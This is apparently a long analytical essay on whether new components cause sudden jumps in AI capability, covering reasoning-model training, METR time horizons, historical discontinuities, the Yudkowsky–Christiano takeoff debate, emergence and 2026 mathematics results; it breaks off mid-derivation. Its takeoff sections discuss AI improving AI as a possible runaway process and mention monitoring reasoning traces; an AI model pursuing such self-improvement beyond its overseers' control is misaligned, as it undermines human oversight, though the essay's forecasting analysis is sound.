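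Different uses become possible at different context lengths. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens can hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and 10 million about six hours. If context windows grew steadily from the first length to the second, they would at some point be long enough to hold a whole morning's work. Epoch AI also suggests that much longer windows could partly substitute for continual learning.

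Workarounds make such thresholds less sharp. When a session outgrows the window, an agent can compress the earlier part and carry on, at the risk of losing details. In October 2026, OpenAI raised the default window of GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens in its coding and office tools, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Users can choose up to a million, but OpenAI considers 500,000 the best balance for most of them. It said the main benefit was that the model has to compress its context much less often. Sessions longer than 272,000 tokens were already possible, so users mostly gained reliability.

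## How suddenly did reasoning models arrive, and what did they unlock?

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of working into its context window, where it tries a method, checks the result and sometimes starts again. People can read this working to monitor the model. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 that December.

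*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of writing out steps to 2022. Researchers found that models solved more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt contained worked examples, and then that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, helps because a network does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. A model that must give 17 × 24 straight away has to find 408 within a token or two. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add those two results.

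Prompting helped larger models more. But it draws on solutions that people have published, which tend to leave out the failed attempts and the checking.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checked answers lets a model find its own way of working. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described a full recipe in January 2025 and called the resulting model R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and showed it no demonstrations. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded an attempt if its final answer matched the known one or its code passed the tests, and also if it kept the working separate from the answer. The program then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

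$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

As an invented example of one update, suppose the model begins a problem by factoring 25% of the time and by guessing values 75% of the time, and only factoring works. In four attempts it factors once and guesses three times, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 (leaving out the reward for format). Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

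The network picks an opening by giving each one a score, which softmax turns into probabilities. An attempt that factored pushes the factoring score by its advantage times (1 − 0.25), and an attempt that guessed pushes it by its advantage times −0.25. The average push is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big[1.73 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (-0.58) \times (-0.25)\big] = 0.43$$

and the guessing score gets the opposite push. With a step size of 0.5, the two scores move apart by 0.43, which multiplies the odds of factoring by 1.54. The probability of factoring rises from 25% to 34%. Nobody told the model that factoring was the better method.

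R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 512 attempts. This took about 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost roughly $202,000 to rent. As in RLHF, a penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference model. But the penalty was weak, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero, so the model could end up very different from the one they started with.

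The model's attempts grew longer during training, and words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first and spiked after step 8,000, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". At about the same time, at step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. Their decision to raise the limit therefore probably caused some of the suddenness.

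### From 9% to 79% on a school contest

The AIME is a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading ordinary model when it came out in May 2024, scored 9.3% on the 2024 questions, and o1 scored 79.2%. R1-Zero's score on the same questions rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training. Memorised answers can't explain much of this, because o1 still solved 12 of the 15 newer questions from 2025, while GPT-4o solved two.

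More computation at run time would not have been enough by itself. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o take the 2024 contest 64 times and used its most common answer to each question, but this raised its score only to 13.4%. Because the attempts were separate, the model could not build on earlier ones or correct their mistakes.

The best comparison is between two models that DeepSeek made from the same pre-trained base. DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary post-training, and DeepSeek-R1 combined R1-Zero's method with demonstrations and human preferences:

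| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The gain was very large in contests but small or negative elsewhere. Guo and colleagues had done little reinforcement learning on software repair because checking each attempt took too long.

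Models had surpassed these scores by late 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Patel (2026) reports in *Noam Brown* that 10,000 copies of a model worked on it for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens. That is about 15 million times as many as DeepSeek-R1 used on an average contest problem. Brown, who helped create o1, says in the interview that models do better the longer they reason, but that nobody wants to wait three years for a reply, so OpenAI runs many copies in parallel. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding tasks.

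### Does this training create ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly does not increase a model's reasoning capacity. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 50% and the base model's is 2%. With 128 attempts, the base model's rises to 92%, while the trained model's stays at 50%.

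Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers also read the working on 25 school problems that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

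This is strong evidence about the training runs Yue and colleagues studied, but those runs were small. In the ones they did themselves, attempts stopped at 8,192 tokens, an eighth of R1-Zero's final limit. They left open whether much more training would change the outcome. A reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that training with a curriculum, which arranges questions by difficulty, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Qu's success in training one small model to combine operations on digits also suggests that training can do this.

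Another practical objection to pass@k is that a base model that is right once in 1,000 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the right one. The number of attempts needed also rises steeply as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Li and Liu's test is based on what the old model could do in a realistic number of attempts. By that standard, training that only draws out existing ability on a short problem can create new ability on a long one.

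Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* takes a position closer to Yue's, arguing that this training suits subjects already covered in pre-training and that using it to learn entirely new kinds of problem is a separate research question. The mathematical results of 2026 make a strict ceiling hard to believe, since nobody would expect a base model without this training to find a solution to Navier–Stokes by chance. But the newer models also had better pre-training and far more computation at run time, so we can't tell from their results how much the reinforcement learning added.

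### A small step and a steeper slope

AIME scores exaggerate the change because contest mathematics suits the method so well. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the index and three other measures, and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. On the index, Epoch AI estimates that ordinary models improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14.

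The same data give a rough size for the step. The best score was 130 in June 2024 and 142.7 in December, when the full o1 came out. How early that was depends on the old rate:

| Old rate | Time that 12.7 points would have taken | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year (GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 4.2 years | 3.7 |
| 6 points a year (all ordinary models) | 2.1 years | 1.6 |
| 8 points a year (an Epoch AI estimate for the period before April 2024) | 1.6 years | 1.1 |

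None of these comes near ten years. The slowest rate is the least reliable, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way. Ordinary models kept improving too, and GPT-4.5 passed o1-mini's score in February 2025.

The timing is less clear than the two lines suggest. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate had nearly doubled, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, and dated the change to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Epoch AI was looking for a single break, and acknowledges that the real acceleration may have been more gradual. Developers were also making several changes in the same months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. A more basic problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that no scale of AI ability has equal intervals, so a rise from 130 to 140 may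 not be the same amount of improvement as one from 150 to 160.

A component can speed up progress while causing hardly any immediate jump. Scale-dependent improvements such as the Transformer do this, and so can components that give developers a new way to use compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 10 points, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, for a gain of about 6 points a year. Developers then add reasoning training, which adds 8 points for every tenfold increase in the compute used for it. They start with very little, so the first model gains little, and then increase it tenfold a year. Progress is now about 14 points a year. Once reasoning training takes up much of the total compute, its share can no longer grow, so its compute grows only as fast as the total and progress slows to about 11 points a year.

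These numbers are invented, except for the 4.1, but R1-Zero's low cost suggests that developers had plenty of room to spend more. The example also implies that part of the faster pace is temporary.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures their progress with the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025), and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of the year (cited in AXRP episode *47*, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

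The doubling time has shortened gradually. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at about 110 days (3.6 months). Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The expansion happened, but it did not produce a very large jump.

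Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the later acceleration more impressive. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

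Reasoning training probably does not directly explain the most recent speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI doing AI research probably caused most of that increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

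The trend may also be a poor guide to work that is hard to check. WeirdML, the measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models five tries at a programming task without outside tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report from their own research. At 80% success, the projections are 33 and 41 times too long.

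### Why the method did not work sooner

Most of the parts needed for reasoning models were available by 2022. OpenAI had used a similar kind of reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, chain-of-thought prompting was public, and mathematics problems with known answers were easy to find. But the base models were too weak. Guo and colleagues first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved.

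The formula for the advantage explains much of this. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that is right 15% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that is right 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance, so almost all of its training is wasted. A smooth improvement in base models can therefore make the method start working fairly abruptly.

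A small model specialised in mathematics also passed that threshold. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, it reached 22.3% on the AIME, against 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned. DeepSeek-V3-Base may have picked up some reasoning from OpenAI's models, because it was trained on web pages containing many of their answers. Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from o1 in this way, because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1.

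Reasoning models also needed long context windows. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per contest problem, more than four times what GPT-3's window could hold. Reasoning training was one of the last parts to arrive, and it worked as well as it did because pre-training had already improved and context windows had grown.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered much less. Yue and colleagues compared six and found only slight differences. Guo and colleagues also tried grading each step of the working and searching through a tree of partial answers. Neither method worked well at scale, though they caution that other researchers might succeed with them. Once one good reasoning model existed, training other models to imitate it worked well. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after its own reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating DeepSeek-R1's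 written solutions. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% this way, three times GPT-4o's result.

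## How often does a new component cause a jump?

Five famous components are a small sample, and people remember them partly because progress seemed to jump when they arrived. AI Impacts searched more widely, looking for jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, measured at the previous rate.

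### Ten jumps of more than a century

The rule in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{old yearly rate}} - \text{years since the last record}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate, made in five years, so it is a 95-year jump. The researchers judged by eye whether the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve. If two records in a row were far above the earlier trend, they started a new, faster trend from the third. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the departure to be clear.

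| Event | Measure | Jump in years | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 | Colossal building in stone |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | A cable under the ocean |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 | A decision to build far bigger |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A cable that kept working |
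| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Range put before accuracy and payload |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft with enough range |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | Energy from nuclear fission |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | Rockets with enough range |
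| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | A new class of material |

Few of these cases look like a single missing component completing a system. The first telegraph cable comes closest, because telegraphs already worked on land and lacked only a link under the ocean. Even then, the gain was limited to short messages. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

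Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners, so years of gradual progress entered the record all at once. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were jumps because their builders wanted something that others had not thought worth the expense, and neither depended on a similar threshold. The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. Ship sizes had been growing at an increasing rate, and if that acceleration was the real trend, the jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

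### How rare that makes them

Large, robust jumps appeared in 32% of the trends AI Impacts surveyed, at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, someone watching 100 measures for ten years would see about one such jump. But AI Impacts started from about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and chose measures where it expected to find jumps. It therefore calls its rate a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Neither of the two AI measures in the survey, chess ratings and AlexNet's image recognition, jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. Chess progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the graph.

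The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps looked big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, four of the 50, or 8%, would count. Among technologies that did jump, the chance of a jump was about 1% a year. The method is quick and subjective, because Sempere mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry. The assumption of a third is reasonable, though, because eight of the 50 were also in AI Impacts' survey, which had found jumps in three of them. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to about 30%, largely on intuition.

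The number of jumps depends heavily on what is measured. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its purpose or its value for money. Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less certain ones, and all other measures had 0.7. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in energy per kilogram, but not clearly one in explosive power per dollar.

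Jumps also tend to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump suggests that further fast progress is likely. Reasoning models fit the pattern fairly well, with a modest jump followed by faster progress.

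One difficulty in applying these rates to AI is that jumps are measured in years of progress. When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a ten-year jump requires a compute-equivalent gain of 4.1¹⁰, or about 1.3 million. Even the largest figure for human feedback, 3,900, is far below that. So a fast-moving field will hardly ever show a ten-year jump, but a three-year jump at this growth rate is equivalent to a 69-fold increase in compute and could easily disrupt a company's safety plans.

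### The missing gear and the slightly worse version

A low base rate is weak evidence about AI if AI differs from other technologies, and some people have long argued that it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in the essay *Hard Takeoff* that the path to powerful AI would include "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights". In one version of this view, a small part could cause a jump. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page about the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that removing gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. Similarly, adding the last small gear could turn a useless machine into a working one, even if that gear is not a great discovery.

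Yudkowsky's main evidence is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power plants. This is better evidence for a jump in ability than for a single missing component as its cause. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* attributes the difference to "a whole bag of design improvements", with one leading to another. Yudkowsky has also pointed out that evolution couldn't have added the last part to a brain that didn't work without it, because every ancestor had to be a working animal. Engineers can build a machine around a part they don't yet have, so in this respect the argument applies better to AI than to brains.

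Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case on the other side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. He answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select animals for their ability to do science or build things, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

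AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) uses a hypothetical gun to explain how effort could smooth progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Suppose guns become 100 times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly 100 times as much to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but value for money does not, because the new gun costs so much more.

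The argument that effort builds up gradually before a threshold works only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether AI Impacts has assumed that they do. Nuclear weapons fit this argument poorly. Grace notes that physicists seem to have recognized that they were possible only after they were already worth developing on a huge scale, so effort could not build up gradually. An AI developer may be in the same position if nobody knows which component is missing.

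Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this question in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November. Yudkowsky agreed that earlier versions usually exist, but denied that their effects are proportionate. He argued that a program with 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one need not have 95% of its ability. His clearest example was a nuclear reactor, in which each round of splitting atoms multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves almost no neutrons, while a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22,000 times the starting number. An engineer can therefore raise the factor smoothly and still go from nothing to a runaway reaction. Yudkowsky expects something similar once AI can improve AI.

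Christiano replied that AI will help with AI research a little before it helps a lot. People would see poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and these would speed up programming considerably before anything drastic happened. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated top professional Go players, as a break in the trend. Christiano attributed much of its gain to a large team taking over a problem that had attracted little money. He expected fewer such surprises in areas where companies were already spending heavily.

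Christiano and Yudkowsky never agreed on a good test. Christiano suggested tracking how much compute a given task requires as methods improve, but Yudkowsky doubted that this measured anything important. Coding assistants have since developed much as Christiano expected, with METR's time horizons doubling at a gradually increasing pace. This is good evidence about progress so far, but weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most AI research, which was the core of Yudkowsky's argument.

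AI Impacts also considered a stronger argument for jumps, that intelligence rests on one simple algorithm. Supporters point out that human intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and that the reasoning needed for Go might be most of what other intellectual work needs. Discovering the algorithm could cause a jump if nobody has found it yet. But if deep learning is already the algorithm, further progress depends mostly on hardware, which would normally grow continuously.

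AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare. It argues that anyone who expects a jump needs a reason to think intelligence is simpler than all those other inventions, or that simple inventions cause more jumps than the record suggests. This is a fair demand for evidence, but it depends heavily on a base rate drawn from ships, bridges and cotton gins. AI Impacts found the arguments for a jump unconvincing "but not decisively so".

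### Testing both arguments on the five cases

The historical cases give Christiano the better record. All five components had weaker predecessors, and none caused a ten-year jump in one step on the main measures available:

| Component | Weaker version beforehand | Largest step, in rough years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on graphics processors | Digit-reading networks trained on one card, 2010 | 3–6, image recognition |
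| The Transformer | Attention added to recurrent networks, 2014 | 1.5–3, training compute in 2017 |
| Human feedback | The same method for summaries; few-shot prompts | 3.5–6, following instructions; none on many benchmarks |
| Long context | Windows that grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens | 3–4, stated length |
| Reasoning training | Step-by-step prompting, 2022 | 1–4, Epoch AI's index |

These cases are famous because people thought they mattered, so this sample, like AI Impacts', is biased toward jumps. If even these components mostly advanced progress by a few years, the average new component surely does less.

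But Yudkowsky was right that a nearly complete system can have very little effect. In 2012 a large convolutional network lost to hand-designed methods until researchers added dropout, and DeepSeek's reasoning recipe failed on its smaller models. A slightly worse version existed in both cases, but it was no better than what people already had, so it didn't change the record.

The missing-gear argument also fits human feedback quite well, since a small amount of extra training transformed how people could use GPT-3. Gains on narrow tests can be much larger than those in the table, as happened with reasoning models in contest mathematics. None of the cases involves a small component that suddenly made a system better at nearly everything.

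There is some evidence that effort smooths progress. AlexNet, the work of three researchers, was probably further ahead of its trend than the first reasoning models, which came from a well-funded industry. I wouldn't put much weight on that comparison, because there are only five cases and the ranges are so wide.

### Twenty-one small changes

A large gain can come from many smaller changes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. In under a year, 21 changes cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three. They included a better method of adjusting the parameters, new connections between layers and less precise arithmetic.

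If the changes had all contributed equally, each would have made training about 1.14 times as fast, because 1.14^21 is roughly 15. The actual steps varied, but none came close to producing the whole speedup alone. Someone who saw only the first and last training times might well assume that one important component had been added in between.

The contest is an imperfect model of the whole field. Its participants started with a Transformer, so the largest known component was already in place. They also tuned everything for one small size of network, and some of the savings came from using the chips better rather than doing less calculation. Many small improvements can account for most of the gains at a fixed size, while one improvement whose benefit grows with scale, such as the Transformer, accounts for most of the gains as compute increases.

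### How scoring creates and hides jumps

Language models can also appear to jump when nobody has added a component. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

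Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused much of this. Exact-match scoring gives the answer to a long sum no credit unless every digit is right. When they scored each answer by its distance from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of tasks appeared under just two scoring rules. They also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a strict enough rule.

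They also found that a small test can make a gradual gain look sudden. A model that answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time. A model ten times as good would score about 1%, and its ability would seem to have come from nothing.

Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scores. Some thresholds therefore seem to come from the models rather than the scoring, but they may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues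 gave small models some extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. From this shift they could sometimes predict when the ability would appear without the extra training, in models using up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

Harsh scoring also suits some tasks, because a program that is 95% correct may not run and a proof with a gap is not valid. If the harm or benefit depends on finishing the whole task, the score that jumps is the one that matters, and the smooth score is useful mainly as a warning.

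Smooth measures can hide important changes too. Loss falls so regularly that researchers can extrapolate it with a line, but *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody knows which level of loss corresponds to which level of skill at chess. An average over many tests can hide a jump on one of them. A nearly solved test can show only small gains, such as Cireşan's on MNIST.

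### A third of the best-known open problems in six months

The best current candidate for a jump in AI is in solving open problems in mathematics, one of the harshest tests because only a complete answer counts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The 32 include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

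AI Impacts' formula needs an old rate. If 32 is more than the total for the previous 34 years, that total was at most 31, or 0.91 a year. The jump is then at least

$$\frac{32}{0.91} - 0.5 \approx 34.6 \text{ years}$$

which AI Impacts would class as moderate, the term it uses for jumps between ten and 100 years. If mathematicians had instead solved four a year throughout, matching their best year, the jump would be only 7.5 years. That rate is far too generous to the past, so I think the larger figure is closer to the truth.

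The result also depends on how the data are spaced. If the 32 problems solved in six months are spread evenly, that is 5.3 a month, and the first and second months would each be about 5.8 years ahead of the old trend. After that, a new trend would begin under AI Impacts' rules. No single month would be ten years ahead unless the earlier total was 17 or fewer. Counted monthly, then, the pace in mathematics changed suddenly, but there was no jump.

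But the results arrived unevenly, with OpenAI releasing 372 at once on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI models had ranked as most important. If the same share of djbinder's top 100 had been settled that day, the total would have been 18, a jump of nearly 20 years. The real number may be lower, because the most discussed problems are probably harder than the rest.

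A single component that explains this is hard to identify. Reasoning training had been public since September 2024. Large teams of agents helped with some famous results, such as Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI said that one agent working from one prompt produced nearly all of the October results (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. An earlier set of ten results from OpenAI's Astra model had cost about $2,000 in total (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Counterexamples made up only 21% of the October results, so the models had not merely become good at searching for them.

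An unpublished component remains possible. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the October proofs and has not explained how it trained the model. But the earlier record suggests gradual improvement that crossed a threshold:

- In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, because mathematicians who had dismissed the models began trying them.
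- In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still gave Olympiad gold as a good baseline for the hardest problems that AI could solve.
- In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result so far, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

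Lesser-known problems had also been getting solved for some time. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website listing Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those changes only recorded rediscovered older solutions, so they are not a clean measure of AI progress, but they do show that a count of famous problems leaves out most of the activity.

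A fairly small improvement can produce many more successes when it carries a model past a threshold. Raising a model's reliability from 95% to 98% on each step of a 100-step proof lifts its success rate from 0.6% to 13%. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, and solved about 6% completely. This low success rate still produced hundreds of results because attempts had become cheap enough to make on thousands of problems, which no group of mathematicians could have done. Part of the jump therefore came from the larger number of attempts.

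In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated but was hard to benchmark. Paper submissions had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but the value of the extra papers was hard to judge. METR's time horizons grew quickly during 2026 without a jump of anywhere near 35 years. Someone following only the most famous problems would have had a few weeks' warning, between the unit distance result and the wave that followed, while someone following contests and the Erdős list would have had about a year.

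## Have researchers named the missing component before it arrived?

Anyone who knows which component is missing can prepare for it before any trend changes. Researchers have often tried to name it, but few have said when it would arrive or roughly how much it would add, and a useful forecast needs both.

### Vanishing gradients, 1991

One of the best diagnoses came from a Munich diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (Hochreiter, 1991), which asked why recurrent networks could hardly learn to remember anything for long. In one example, a network steers a vehicle through a maze and receives an error signal only when the vehicle reaches a dead end. The wrong turn may have come many steps earlier, and training has to trace the error back to it.

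Backpropagation does this one step at a time. For a single unit with a connection of weight *w* to itself, the error signal ϑ at step *t* is

$$\vartheta(t) = f'(s(t)) \cdot w \cdot \vartheta(t+1)$$

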